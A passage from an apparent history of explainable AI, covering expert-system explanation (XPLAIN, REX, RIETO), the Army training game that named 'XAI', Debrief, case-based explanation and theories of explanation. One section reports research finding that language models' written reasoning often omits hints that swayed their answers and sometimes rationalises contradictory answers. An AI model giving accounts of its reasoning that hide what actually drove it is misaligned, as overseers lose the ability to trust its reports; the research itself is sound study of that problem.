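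Swartout at first expected to write the records of development by hand because he thought automatic programming was too hard. The work convinced him that once the knowledge needed for good explanations was in place, writing the program from it took little more effort. That may well hold for a small, well-understood subject like digitalis dosing, but Swartout had rebuilt only part of the adviser. The Writer had not yet produced the routines for judging whether the drug was helping, or the model of how the body removes it. The evidence that the new explanations were better was also limited. Swartout compared the old and new printouts and judged the new ones better, which they clearly are as answers to "why?", but he reported no second round of trials with medical students.

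The approach continued in a larger framework, Explainable Expert Systems, which DARPA supported through its Strategic Computing Initiative. Swartout, Paris and Moore wrote in *Explanations in knowledge systems* (1991) that the framework captured several aspects of a system's design for use in explanations: justifications of the system's actions, its general problem-solving strategies, and descriptions of its terminology. Clancey had already made such strategies explicit in NEOMYCIN. The descriptions of terms would have helped answer questions like the one about "stable" kidneys, which XPLAIN had not attempted.

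### Explaining as a second problem

Teachers sometimes give an explanation that is wrong but close enough to the truth for a student to build on. XPLAIN could not do this, though Swartout thought it would be useful. An early version of the digitalis adviser cut the dose by a fixed percentage whenever potassium fell below a threshold, while the latest version cut it more the lower the potassium was. Swartout suggested keeping earlier versions as a source of "white lies", so that the user would first learn about the threshold and then about how the current version differed.

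REX departed from the program's steps on principle. Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, treated explanation as a complex problem in its own right, and described the approach at greater length in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992). They too thought that traces served engineers far better than users, and that an effective explanation often had to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information the expert system had not used. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguished the line of reasoning, which the expert system follows to its result, from the line of explanation, which a separate process builds for the user.

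A bigger version of the plant adviser might test for aphids, then fungus, then lack of light, reject all three, and conclude from the yellow leaves and wet soil that the plant has had too much water. Its line of reasoning is this whole sequence, including the causes it rejected. A reconstructive explainer takes the conclusion and some of the facts, and looks for plausible connections between them in its own store of knowledge. It might find that standing water keeps air from the roots and that roots without air cannot supply the leaves. Its line of explanation then runs from the wet soil to the roots to the yellow leaves. The owner can follow this easily, and it includes the fact about air, which she could not get from the rules. But she would not learn that the program had checked for aphids, or that the program had reached its conclusion without using any facts about roots.

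REX's explainer could solve the original problem, so it was in effect a second expert system. Its explanations could still follow the first system's trace more or less closely, so an engineer could get an account that stayed close to the program's steps, while a user got one that departed further from them.

Wick's main argument for letting explanations depart from the program's own steps was based on how human experts explain themselves. Experts do not remember every step they took in solving a problem, so they combine what they do remember with other knowledge, for example from textbooks. Wick thought this might partly explain why their explanations are so good. The comparison gives good reason to expect that users will find such explanations natural, but little reason to trust them, since an expert who fills gaps in memory from a textbook may report what the textbook recommends rather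 than what he or she did.

There were also practical arguments for letting the explanation depart from the program's reasoning. Engineers could then choose whatever method solved the problem best, even one that no user could understand. Wick also pointed out that people explaining a problem to a colleague often notice something they had missed. An expert system might benefit in the same way. If it had learned a rule from experience, a separate attempt to justify the rule could turn up exceptions that the learning procedure had overlooked and that replaying the program's trace would not reveal.

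Wick judged XPLAIN's explanations excellent but said they seemed best suited to engineers. That criticism is hard to accept for the answer about potassium, which is almost entirely medical and reads much like what Swartout told the subjects in 1979. It fits better when the doctor asks for an overview and receives a numbered list of assessments that the program will combine.

According to Wick, researchers at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly over whether explanation was a primary task of an expert system, as important as solving the problem. By a 1993 workshop, most participants agreed that it was.

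### A lathe planner and a second opinion

Otto Kühn and Andreas Birk, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, took the reconstructive approach to its limit. Their 1993 paper, *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, describes RIETO, a tool that explains plans without using any of the trace. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and a production plan lists the cuts that turn, say, a plain cylinder into a drive shaft. RIETO works from the job description, the finished plan and a knowledge base of rules collected from textbooks, catalogues and experts, so it works the same way whether a program or a person wrote the plan.

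Suppose the plan calls for a rough cut in cast iron at a cutting speed of 500, with the tool advancing 0.45 mm per rotation, and the user wants to know why the speed is 500. RIETO selects a rule in four steps:

1. It collects every rule with a conclusion about cutting speed, including rules that recommend some other speed.
2. It discards rules whose conditions don't hold for this job, such as those for alloyed steel.
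3. It keeps the rules that agree with the whole plan. One of Kühn and Birk's examples recommends, for rough cuts in cast iron, a speed below 800 and an advance below 0.8 mm per rotation. The plan satisfies both. Had the advance been 0.9 mm, RIETO would have discarded the rule even though the speed was fine, because the rule would not really have supported the plan.
4. If several rules are left, it chooses the one that fits the case most closely.

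The user then sees the rule in ordinary language and can ask why it holds. RIETO prints the reason stored with the rule, in this case that the tool would otherwise wear quickly. If the user asks again, RIETO names the textbook or expert the rule came from. If no rule survives the third step, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the speed and lists the rules that recommend a different one. The user can also propose another speed and see the arguments for and against it. Neither MYCIN nor XPLAIN offered an independent check on its own advice.

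RIETO's answer, however, doesn't show how the planner arrived at 500. Kühn and Birk raised this objection themselves, under a heading about whether such an explanation deceives the user. A convincing explanation may cite knowledge that the planner didn't apply to this job and won't apply to similar ones. They agreed that this rules out reconstruction for developers, who need the trace to verify that the planner works correctly. But they thought the person at the lathe mostly needs to know whether the plan is good.

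They compared three plans: the one that would work best in practice, the one the planner produced, and the one that RIETO's arguments would favour. RIETO misleads the user if the plan it favours is far from the best one, but a difference from the planner's plan matters much less. They also expected RIETO's assessment to be better than the planner's, because a planner has to leave out some relevant knowledge to finish at all, while RIETO can apply the whole knowledge base to a single feature of the plan.

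The reply is a good defence of second opinions. But RIETO and the planner share a knowledge base, so a wrong rule could cause errors in both, and Kühn and Birk offered no measurements to support their expectation. They also answered only half of the objection. A user who sees one plan may care only about that plan. But someone who relies on the planner every day needs some idea of how it will behave on the next job, and RIETO's answer gives no evidence about that.

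The old digitalis adviser was right to give less digitalis to patients with myxedema, but it did so because its programmers had wrongly classed the disease as a sensitivity. A reconstructive tool like RIETO, given a good medical textbook, would have justified the smaller dose on the grounds that these patients' kidneys remove the drug more slowly. The doctor would have learned some correct physiology and had no reason to suspect a fault in the program. The old adviser's printout was clumsy, but it contained the words "sensitivity due to thyroid function", which a cardiologist could have challenged. The reconstructed account may therefore be better for judging a single piece of advice, but it can conceal the errors that someone judging the program needs to find.

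### The written reasoning of language models

The same dispute has returned with language models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. The text looks like a trace, and it affects the answer because the model produces each word partly from the words before it. But the calculation that selects the words happens inside the network, and the text may leave out things that influenced it. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it matches what led to the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the options. When a model changed its answer to the hinted one, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned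 it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

Planted hints are artificial, and models may behave differently without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of ordinary questions that cannot have the same answer, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, so the arguments cannot have decided the answers. This happened with 13 per cent of the pairs for GPT-4o mini, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. These figures are much lower than those from the hint experiment, but they do not contradict them, because the method detects only models that contradict themselves. It would miss a model that followed a professor's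 hint and invented a different reason. REX's designers knew that the line of explanation could differ from the line of reasoning and could set how far apart they were, whereas someone reading a language model's reasoning has no such setting and usually no second record to compare it with.

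## Full Spectrum Command: the training game that used the name XAI

In Full Spectrum Command, a computer game for training US Army officers, the player commanded about 120 simulated infantry soldiers. After a mission, the player could click on any friendly soldier in the replay and choose from a menu of questions about what that soldier's platoon was doing, none of which began with "why". Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) called this feature Explainable AI, or XAI, in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. Its answers came from a log of what the program had done, so they resembled MYCIN's explanations more than REX's.

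### From an order to a soldier's movements

The Institute for Creative Technologies at the University of Southern California developed the game with Quicksilver Software. The player was a captain fighting insurgents in a virtual copy of the Army's urban training site at Fort Benning, Georgia. Before the mission, the player filled in a table that gave each platoon a task for each stage of the plan. During the mission, the player saw only what a captain on the ground would see, and could change the plan by radio. An after-action review followed, which is the Army's usual way of working out what happened in an exercise, why it happened and what to do better.

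The program broke each order down through several levels before any soldier moved. If a platoon had to clear a building, the program split the task into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. It assigned one squad to the perimeter and the rest of the platoon to the assault. It then divided the assault by floor and by room, and gave each room to a fire team of about four soldiers. Finally, it chose where each soldier should stand in the room. A separate part of the program handled reactions such as taking cover and returning fire.

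With so many layers, players could easily miss how their orders affected what they saw. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would feel their orders made no difference, or would blame the AI instead of their own plan when a mission failed.

### The log and the five questions

During a mission, the program logged five kinds of event: a shot, the creation of a unit, a change to a unit, the assignment of a task, and a change in a task's status. A mission lasted between 30 minutes and two hours and produced thousands or tens of thousands of records. At the start of the review, the XAI feature read them all and marked nine kinds of key event on a timeline. Six were the killing or wounding of a friendly soldier, an enemy soldier or a civilian. The other three were a friendly unit's first contact with the enemy, the start of a platoon's task and the completion of one. "First contact" meant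 the first time a soldier in the unit fired at the enemy, so the timeline did not mark contact for a unit that came under fire but did not shoot back.

The menu offered five questions:

1. What is the platoon's mission?
2. What is the platoon's mission status?
3. How is the platoon task organized?
4. How many soldiers are in the platoon?
5. What is the platoon's ammo status?

A typical answer to the first question was "2nd platoon's mission is clear building", followed by the mission's two steps, securing the perimeter and assaulting the building. The program produced these answers by filling in sentence templates, as MYCIN had done with its rules. Players could only choose questions from a fixed menu, so the program could answer all of them.

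Most of the answers are status reports. The answer about the mission comes closest to MYCIN's HOW command, because it goes down one level from a task to its parts. The program had no equivalent of MYCIN's WHY command, although its log recorded which larger task each sub-task came from. Such a command could have explained that a squad was securing the perimeter because its platoon was clearing the building. The player also could not look up how the program divided each task, because those instructions were in the game's C++ code.

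### Debrief: running the decision again

The idea of logging behaviour and examining it afterwards came partly from Debrief, an earlier system for simulated fighter pilots that answered questions about why a pilot had acted. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes how Debrief identified which facts had affected a decision by changing them and running the decision again.

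In Johnson's example, a simulated pilot on patrol meets an unknown aircraft, receives confirmation that it is hostile and shoots it down. Afterwards, the user selects the line "I started using my weapons" from a summary of the mission and requests an explanation. Debrief then works as follows:

1. It recalls the situation in which the pilot program made the decision.
2. It runs the pilot program in that situation, disconnected from the simulator, to check that it makes the same decision again.
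3. It removes one fact and runs the program again. If the program now chooses a different action, the fact mattered.
4. It repeats this for the other facts. If an object such as the enemy aircraft turns out to matter, Debrief tests the facts about it one at a time.

Debrief needed seven of these altered runs, two to establish that the other aircraft mattered and five to find out which of its features did. The decision depended partly on the aircraft being hostile and on the rules of engagement permitting an attack. Debrief also showed that under slightly different circumstances the pilot might have flown towards the other aircraft. It stored the results of the runs, so it needed fewer to explain a similar decision later.

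More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical mission, and the explanation included none of them. There was still good reason to consider it faithful, because Debrief tested the same program that had made the decision. REX, by contrast, needed a separate knowledge base for its explanations.

Debrief could miss that a decision depended on the absence of something, unless the programmers had recorded the absence explicitly, for instance with the value "unknown". Removing facts one at a time can also miss relevant facts when each is sufficient on its own. If either of two reports would have been enough to identify an aircraft as hostile, removing one does not change the identification, so neither report seems to matter. Debrief also could not justify the rules of engagement themselves.

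Johnson tried the system with fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve and reported, without giving figures, that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour. The reservists often wanted to know why the simulated pilot had believed something, so Johnson added a type of question about beliefs.

The XAI feature in Full Spectrum Command could recall the state of a task at any moment but did not test "what if" changes. Van Lent and colleagues considered Debrief too dependent on Soar, the software framework behind the simulated pilot. Johnson had written that Debrief's techniques took advantage of some of Soar's features but were not specific to it. The two views are compatible, since Debrief's code relied on Soar's learning mechanism but other programs could use the idea of rerunning a decision.

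### Why the squads stopped explaining themselves

Early versions of the XAI feature also answered questions about squads and fire teams. The developers removed these answers partly to keep players focused on their platoons, which are a company commander's immediate subordinates. They also removed them because the explanations revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine, which someone watching the soldiers would not have noticed. The game departed from doctrine in places because the Army's experts could not agree on how to interpret it and because development time was short.

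Instead of removing the answers, the developers could have hidden them only from players, much as XPLAIN hid programmers' steps from doctors. Keeping the answers from players was reasonable, since players were supposed to be learning doctrine and might have learned something else from an accurate account of what the simulated squads did. But the people who had to decide whether the simulated soldiers were realistic enough for training needed that account.

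Two years later, members of the same group, including van Lent, argued that explanations were valuable because they exposed errors of this sort. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) gave the example of a simulated rifleman that fails to check its rules of engagement before firing. An observer might have to watch many runs before the rifleman fired when the rules forbade it. With a good explanation system, the observer could ask about a single shot and see whether the check was part of the rifleman's reasoning.

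### Why secure the perimeter first?

A player could learn that a squad had to secure the perimeter before the assault began, but not why. The program's task knowledge contained the order of the steps but not their purpose, so the simulated soldiers carried them out "by rote", as van Lent and colleagues put it. A captain needs to know why the perimeter must be secured first to judge what to do when there are too few soldiers for both jobs.

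MYCIN's tetracycline rule had the same gap, and van Lent and colleagues acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the problem. They thought writing a reason into every task would be unwieldy, because developers would have to do extra work whenever they added or changed a task. They preferred to encode the basic principles of tactics and have an automated planner work out the tasks from them. Behaviour and explanations would then come from the same source and always match. Swartout's XPLAIN had done essentially this for digitalis two decades earlier, but in 2004 it was still future work for the team. It might also have been harder for them, because Swartout could take the effects of low potassium from medical knowledge, whereas the game's developers had trouble getting experts to agree on what the doctrine meant.

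### What the Army measured

In 2003 the Army Research Institute evaluated the game on a course for infantry captains at Fort Benning. Of the soldiers who used it, 88 per cent rated its realism "excellent" or "adequate". Sixty per cent thought the game had high training value, and 18 per cent thought it had little or none. The soldiers ranked the behaviour of their own troops as the most important area of realism and enemy behaviour second. Van Lent and colleagues inferred that players had watched the AI closely and that most found it acceptable. The results included nothing about the XAI feature, which the team planned to evaluate separately.

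*Training Effectiveness Evaluation of the Full Spectrum Command Game* (Christ and Beal, 2004) appears to describe the same study. It involved 54 officers, half of whom played the game in addition to their normal coursework. If so, the percentages come from the opinions of about 27 people. The researchers also had officers from both groups command a company in a different simulation to see how well they adapted their decisions, but flaws in the procedure confounded the comparison. The evaluation therefore provides no sound evidence that the game improved the officers' decisions, and it did not test the effect of the explanations.

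### Starting again with other people's soldiers

The team then rebuilt the XAI system to work with two simulators, Full Spectrum Command and an Army simulation called OneSAF. In 2005, Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues described the difficulties in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, admitting that with the game they were "learning from our own mistakes". The old log, for example, showed a task created and then updated four times within two thousandths of a second. The program was only filling in details, but an explanation that followed the log closely would have suggested that a soldier kept changing its mind. The game's code also organised soldiers into groups that usually did not match real Army units.

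The rebuilt system could answer more questions, but it still could not answer any that began with "why". In OneSAF, a fire team about to clear a room first throws in a grenade to suppress enemy fire. The simulator represented this as one step in a procedure and did not record its purpose, so the XAI system could not explain why the team threw the grenade.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring* (Lane, Core and colleagues, also 2005) includes a sample dialogue in which a simulated enemy soldier gives inconsistent replies. After the user moves to a later point in the battle, the soldier reports that he is withdrawing. When the user then asks about his health, he replies that he has been killed in action. The two replies presumably drew on different data, and nothing in the system compared them.

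By 2006 the group was more openly critical. Core and colleagues wrote that designers of explanation systems for simulations "have not heeded the lessons learned" from expert systems. They considered their two examples, Debrief and the 2004 version of XAI, too closely tied to one AI system. The criticism is a little harsh, because both projects had taken note of the lessons but had not found a practical way to use them. Johnson had cited the work of Clancey and Swartout and argued that their methods were hard to apply to a pilot that had to perceive, plan and react in real time. The 2004 paper had described the problem of missing reasons and proposed a remedy much like Swartout's.

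Core and colleagues recognised one cause of the difficulty. Swartout could build an expert system and its explanations together, while they had to explain soldiers that other people had already programmed. They set out three ways of getting a simulation's behaviours into an explanation system:

| Method | Best suited to | Main cost | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import them automatically | Simulations that use explicit plans | The simulation must already represent goals, and the preconditions and effects of actions | Explanations are easy to keep up to date |
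| Import them semi-automatically | Simulations that use rules | Someone must mark the goals, preconditions and effects in the rules | Easier to maintain than a hand-built version, with fewer demands on the simulation |
| Build a separate version by hand | Simulations that use ordinary program code | Experts must supply what is missing, and developers must copy every later change | Works with any simulation |

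Rules need marking because their conditions serve different purposes. A rule for firing a weapon might require that the soldier has ammunition, that no friendly soldier is in the way and that the rule has not already run. The first is a precondition of shooting, the second concerns when to hold fire, and the third is bookkeeping. Clancey had found the same mixture in MYCIN's alcoholism rule. With a hand-built version, someone might also change the simulation and forget to change the explanations. An accurate explanation therefore takes much less work to produce when the program's goals are already written in a form that other software can read.

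The group's next system did answer some "why" questions. In a simulation for teaching negotiation, the student plays an Army captain who must persuade a doctor to move a clinic away from a planned operation. In the sample session, the captain reveals that the Army will attack, and the doctor ends the conversation. When the student later asks why the negotiation failed, the doctor replies, "I no longer trusted the Captain". The student can then ask why the doctor's sense of shared goals had fallen, and learns that the captain had committed to something the doctor did not want. The developers had linked the rules about trust to English paraphrases by hand, so these answers could go out of date if the rules changed. As with XPLAIN and myxedema, the work on explanation exposed errors in the program. The group found several bugs when it imported the simulation's model of physical actions. It had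 not yet evaluated the new system.

Taylor, Knudsen and Holt did run a small test of a rival system that year, described in *Explaining Agent Behavior* (2006). They followed REX in putting the explainer outside the simulated pilot, partly because Debrief had slowed its pilot down. Twelve people watched three recorded missions, in which the pilot acted correctly, chose the wrong missile or began an intercept too early. Half saw a display with explanations and half saw a simpler one. Those with explanations described the pilot's reasoning better and detected errors more consistently. However, the groups were tiny, and the fuller display also showed the enemy's range and direction, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

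### Who coined the term?

Core and colleagues stated that the 2004 paper had coined the term "explainable artificial intelligence". Van Lent worked on both papers, so the claim is not independent, but no earlier use of the exact phrase has been found. Later surveys generally agree. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* credits the 2004 paper with the first use of the abbreviation, and *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) credits it with the term. *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain* (2023) dates even the word "explainability" to 2004. This seems to give the 2004 paper too much credit, since Swartout and colleagues had named their framework Explainable Expert Systems by 1991, and van Lent and colleagues cited it.

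The name spread slowly at first. In 2006, Taylor and colleagues were working on almost the same problem, but they used "Explainable AI" as the name of the earlier system and described their own subject as explaining behaviour. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers on explainable AI and interpretable machine learning, included only five papers from 2014 and three from 2015, with a steady rise from 2016. The review suggests that the topic may have been less popular before then, or that researchers were not yet using the terms. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* dates the term's wide use to after DARPA adopted it.

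These counts are better evidence of the name's use than of the amount of research. Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, assembled about 5,200 papers, mostly through keywords and citations, and warned that the vocabulary is much more recent than the research. A search for "explainable AI" would miss MYCIN, XPLAIN, and Debrief, which came closer to explaining why a program had acted than the first system called XAI did.

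## Case-based reasoning: transparency and justification as separate goals

While van Lent's group was working on simulated soldiers, other researchers were studying explanation in case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. A case-based program can show the user the old case, which seems to show both how the program reached its answer and why the user should believe it. Researchers came to treat these as separate goals, transparency and justification, and turned to philosophy for a clearer idea of what an explanation is.

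### Reasoning from old records

Suppose the garden centre gives up its if-then rules and loads its program with records of several hundred sick plants, each with the symptoms, the treatment and the result. A customer types in that her peace lily has yellow leaves, soil at 8 on the ten-point wetness scale and four hours of light a day. The program then works in four steps:

1. It scores every record for similarity. The same leaf colour counts as 1. Wetness and light each count as 1 minus a tenth of the difference, and the program averages the three. Record 212, a spider plant with yellow leaves, soil at 7 and six hours of light, scores (1 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.9. Record 57, a plant with yellow leaves, soil at 5 and four hours of light, scores (1 + 0.7 + 1) / 3 = 0.9 as well.
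2. To break the tie, it displays a question about whether there are fine webs under the leaves. Plant 57 had them, because it had spider mites. The customer finds none, so the program chooses record 212.
3. It adapts the old treatment. The staff had moved plant 212 into a litre of dry compost, and it recovered. The lily's pot is twice as big, so the program recommends two litres.
4. When the staff learn what became of the lily, they add it as a new record.

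*Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner* (Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt, 2008) compares a case to a very long rule, with the symptoms as its conditions and the treatment as its conclusion, and then lists how the two differ. A rule states a general pattern and applies only when its conditions match exactly, while a case records one event and can be useful even when it matches only in part. Rules are supposed to be small, independent and consistent, but cases can be long and can repeat one another. A case-based program at a garden centre can give advice before anyone has worked out a general principle about watering.

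This also seemed to solve the problem of explanation. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) quoted David Leake's 1996 argument that neural networks could not explain their decisions, and that rule-based systems had to cite rules the user might not understand or accept. A case-based system could present actual prior cases, which Leake said gave "compelling support" for its conclusions. The customer can easily picture a spider plant that recovered, even if she has no opinion about a rule on soil wetness.

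### Blood alcohol: cases against rules

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, of Trinity College Dublin, observed in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (2003) that people often mentioned this advantage but had hardly studied it. Earlier work had mostly used cases that already contained explanations, which somebody had to write. The researchers wanted to know whether a similar case alone was a good enough explanation. They built a program that predicted a person's blood-alcohol level from past cases, and compared its explanations with rule-based explanations of the predictions. The case-based explanations scored significantly better.

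Nugent and Cunningham later cited the experiment as support for the claim that cases are more convincing than rules "in some domains". The qualification matters because most adults have some experience of drinking and can compare themselves with another drinker, whereas someone else's blood-test results would mean little to most of them. The result must also depend on which rules were used, since a case can easily be more convincing than a clumsy rule. People who find the explanations convincing may still be unable to tell when to disbelieve the program.

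The most similar case is often not the most convincing one. Cummins and Bridge imagined a friend who tries to convince you that you are over the drink limit by pointing to somebody else. Someone of your sex and weight who had eaten and drunk the same amount might sway you, but your friend may not know such a person. Suppose you have drunk six units. If the nearest match drank seven and was over the limit, you can reply that you drank less. You can't say that about someone who drank five units and was still over the limit, though that person is just as similar to you. Cummins and Bridge called this a more marginal instance and thought it was what the friend needed.

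Cunningham and Nugent also concluded, in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2009), that simply supplying the nearest case had shortcomings. They wanted programs to select cases for their usefulness as explanations, and warned that users might not see why a case was relevant. Their advice is sensible, but it gives up part of what had made cases attractive. If a program predicts from one case and displays another because it is more persuasive, the displayed case is no longer a trace of its reasoning but a reconstructive explanation like REX's, though one made of true records.

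Doyle and Cunningham's *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System* describes a program that advised doctors on bronchiolitis, a lung infection of small children. The program supported each recommendation with selected past cases, text explaining which of their features mattered for the current patient, and an estimate of its confidence. An evaluation in a clinical setting found that these explanations made the system more useful to practitioners. Since the doctors received all three together, the text or the confidence estimate may have helped as much as the cases. *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005) is a related report on users' confidence.

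### Five goals for one piece of advice

Whether a case makes a good explanation depends on what the user wants from it. Leake (1991) criticised theories that judged explanations by fixed criteria and treated all valid explanations as equally good. In 2005, Frode Sørmo, Jörg Cassens and Agnar Aamodt set out five goals that a user might have. In the summary by Kofod-Petersen and colleagues, transparency means explaining how the system reached its answer, and justification means explaining why the answer is good. The other three goals are relevance (explaining why a question the system asks is important), conceptualisation (explaining what the system's terms mean) and learning (teaching the user about the subject).

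"Transparency" here means something narrower than access to a whole system. A program could be transparent about one answer by displaying its trace, even if the rest of its records stayed closed.

Suppose the customer with the peace lily reads this on the screen: "Repot in two litres of dry compost. The closest record is no. 212, a spider plant (90 per cent similar), which recovered after repotting."

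| Goal | What she might ask | What the output gives her |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How did the program get this answer? | The record and its score, but not the sum behind the score or the reason for two litres |
| Justification | Why is repotting a good idea? | One plant that recovered, perhaps for some other reason |
| Relevance | Why did it ask about webs? | Nothing |
| Conceptualisation | Does slightly damp compost count as dry? | Nothing |
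| Learning | How do I keep my other plants healthy? | Very little |

Printing the sum, (1 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 3, and the doubling of the compost would make the explanation fully transparent, but it would add nothing to the justification, because she still would not know how repotting helps. A sentence about roots needing air would justify the advice but would not describe how the program reached it. Kofod-Petersen and colleagues thought justification was often preferable and noted that showing the reasoning trace could even be counterproductive.

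The system should explain its question about webs differently, by stating that two records were equally close and that checking for webs would separate them. McSherry (2005) built a recommender system that could explain any question this way, by showing how it would discriminate between competing cases. The user's doubt about "dry" resembles the trouble Swartout's subjects had with "stable" kidneys, and she needs a definition or a test, such as squeezing a handful of soil. For learning, a trainee at the garden centre would probably benefit most from seeing records 212 and 57 side by side, because both plants had yellow leaves but only one had been overwatered.

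CREEK, the Norwegian group's own case-based system, supported three of the five goals: transparency, justification and conceptualisation. The researchers tried it experimentally in a system for hospital wards, where it had to recognise the type of situation under way. In their example, it matches a new situation to an old one because both involve the same nurse and the same two roles, and the times are 10:02 and 10:40. For transparency, CREEK displays a diagram of the links between the two cases. The diagram labels the nurse "SPL8", and CREEK served the goal of conceptualisation by having users explore the knowledge base to find out what that label means.

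Its justification was weaker. A user who wondered why the two times matched could learn that CREEK rated them 95 per cent similar, since times in the system ran from 09:50 to 16:10. This explains how CREEK calculated the match, but not why two events at similar times are likely to be the same kind of event. The figure also seems slightly high. If similarity falls in proportion to the gap, 38 minutes out of 380 should give 90 per cent. But CREEK stored clock times as whole numbers, so its range ran from 950 to 1610, and a gap of 38 in 660 gives about 94. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that CREEK did not represent time correctly, but judged the values good enough for matching. They probably were, but the example illustrates transparency rather than justification, because a developer could use it to find the fault.

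### Laws, contrasts and remembered explanations

The five goals came with a survey of older theories of explanation. Philosophers of science had argued for decades over Carl Hempel's theory that explaining an event means deducing it from at least one general law and a statement of the particular conditions. For the lily, the law might be that any peace lily whose roots get no air for a month turns yellow, and the condition might be that this lily's roots got no air for a month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel's papers and the reaction to them structured later discussion "to an extraordinary degree".

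A MYCIN trace somewhat resembles one of Hempel's deductions, with general rules, facts about a patient and a conclusion. The rules were not laws, and most of their conclusions were uncertain, but stricter rules would not have satisfied Clancey's students, who wanted to know why the rules held. In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel pointed out that his models did not cover every use of the word "explain", such as explaining the rules of a contest, the meaning of a cuneiform inscription, or how to repair a radio. Much of what people want from an advice program is explanation of these kinds. The customer's question about dry compost concerns meaning, and a question about how to repot a lily is much like one about how to repair a radio.

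In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and held that such a question always involves a contrast. "Why repot the lily?" may mean "rather than treat it for mites", and the answer is that it has no webs. It may also mean "rather than just water it less", and then the answer is about how long the old soil will take to dry. A program that responds only to the words will often answer the wrong question. MYCIN's developers had found that simple questions could mean four or five different things.

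Van Fraassen also let the context determine which facts are relevant to the question. Critics objected that this allows too many answers. If the customer and the shop assistant both believe in astrology, the position of Saturn could become a relevant answer to why the leaves are yellow. The theory works well for identifying what a person wants to know, but ruling out bad answers requires something more.

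Roger Schank's theory came from AI and is the closest to case-based reasoning. *Creativity and Learning in a Case-Based Explainer* (Schank and Leake, 1989) proposed that people often explain a new event by remembering an old explanation and adapting it. Schank called the stored explanations explanation patterns. The program SWALE was named after a successful young racehorse whose sudden death in 1984 it tried to explain. One pattern it recalled came from the death of Jim Fixx, a writer on jogging who died while running because exertion overtaxed his diseased heart. Adapted to the horse, the pattern suggested that racing had brought out a hidden heart defect. SWALE could use an old case to suggest why a new event happened because its cases contained causes. The blood-alcohol program's cases contained only facts about drinkers, which made them much easier to collect.

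### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl wanted a definition of explanation that was about causes and took account of what the listener knew. They had in mind a standard objection to theories like Hempel's. Given the position of the sun, one can deduce the length of a shadow from the height of the flagpole casting it, but one can also deduce the height from the shadow. Only the first deduction sounds like an explanation. Definitions based on logical implication or statistical dependence do not distinguish between the two.

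Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe the world by variables and equations. Each equation represents one mechanism, and shows how a variable would change if somebody intervened on another. A context fixes everything that the equations leave open, so it amounts to one complete way things might have been. Let M be such a causal model, φ the event to explain, and K the set of contexts that the listener considers possible. Then X = x, meaning that one or more variables X have the values x, is an explanation of φ relative to K if four conditions hold:

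- **EX1:** φ is true in every context in K.
- **EX2:** X = x is a sufficient cause of φ in every context in K in which X = x is true.
- **EX3:** X is minimal, so no subset of X satisfies EX2.
- **EX4:** X = x is false in at least one context in K and true in at least one other.

The listener already accepts that the event happened but doesn't yet know whether the proposed fact is true. The fact would be a cause of the event whatever else is true, and it contains nothing unnecessary. "Sufficient cause" is a technical term that roughly means that changing X would have prevented φ, if necessary with some other variables held at chosen values.

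Their main example is a forest fire with two possible arsonists. Suppose that it takes both of their matches to burn down the forest, that lightning could also do it alone, and that an investigator considers three contexts possible:

1. Only the first arsonist dropped a match, and lightning struck.
2. Only the second arsonist dropped a match, and lightning struck.
3. Both dropped matches, and there was no lightning.

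"The first arsonist dropped a match" is true in contexts 1 and 3, but it fails EX2 because lightning burned the forest in context 1. "Both dropped matches" is an explanation because it is true only in context 3, where it is a cause, and neither half would be enough alone. If the investigator learns that there was no lightning, only context 3 is left. She then already knows why the forest burned, and EX4 rules out every explanation because no statement can be true in one of her contexts and false in another.

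The listener may also not know the mechanism. Halpern and Pearl borrow the case of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. His job is the explanation for someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but not where he worked. Someone who already knows about the job needs to be told the connection between asbestos fibres and cancer, and Halpern and Pearl's full definition allows an explanation to include part of a causal model. Clancey's students were in much the same position as this second listener, because they knew that the patient was taking steroids but not why it mattered.

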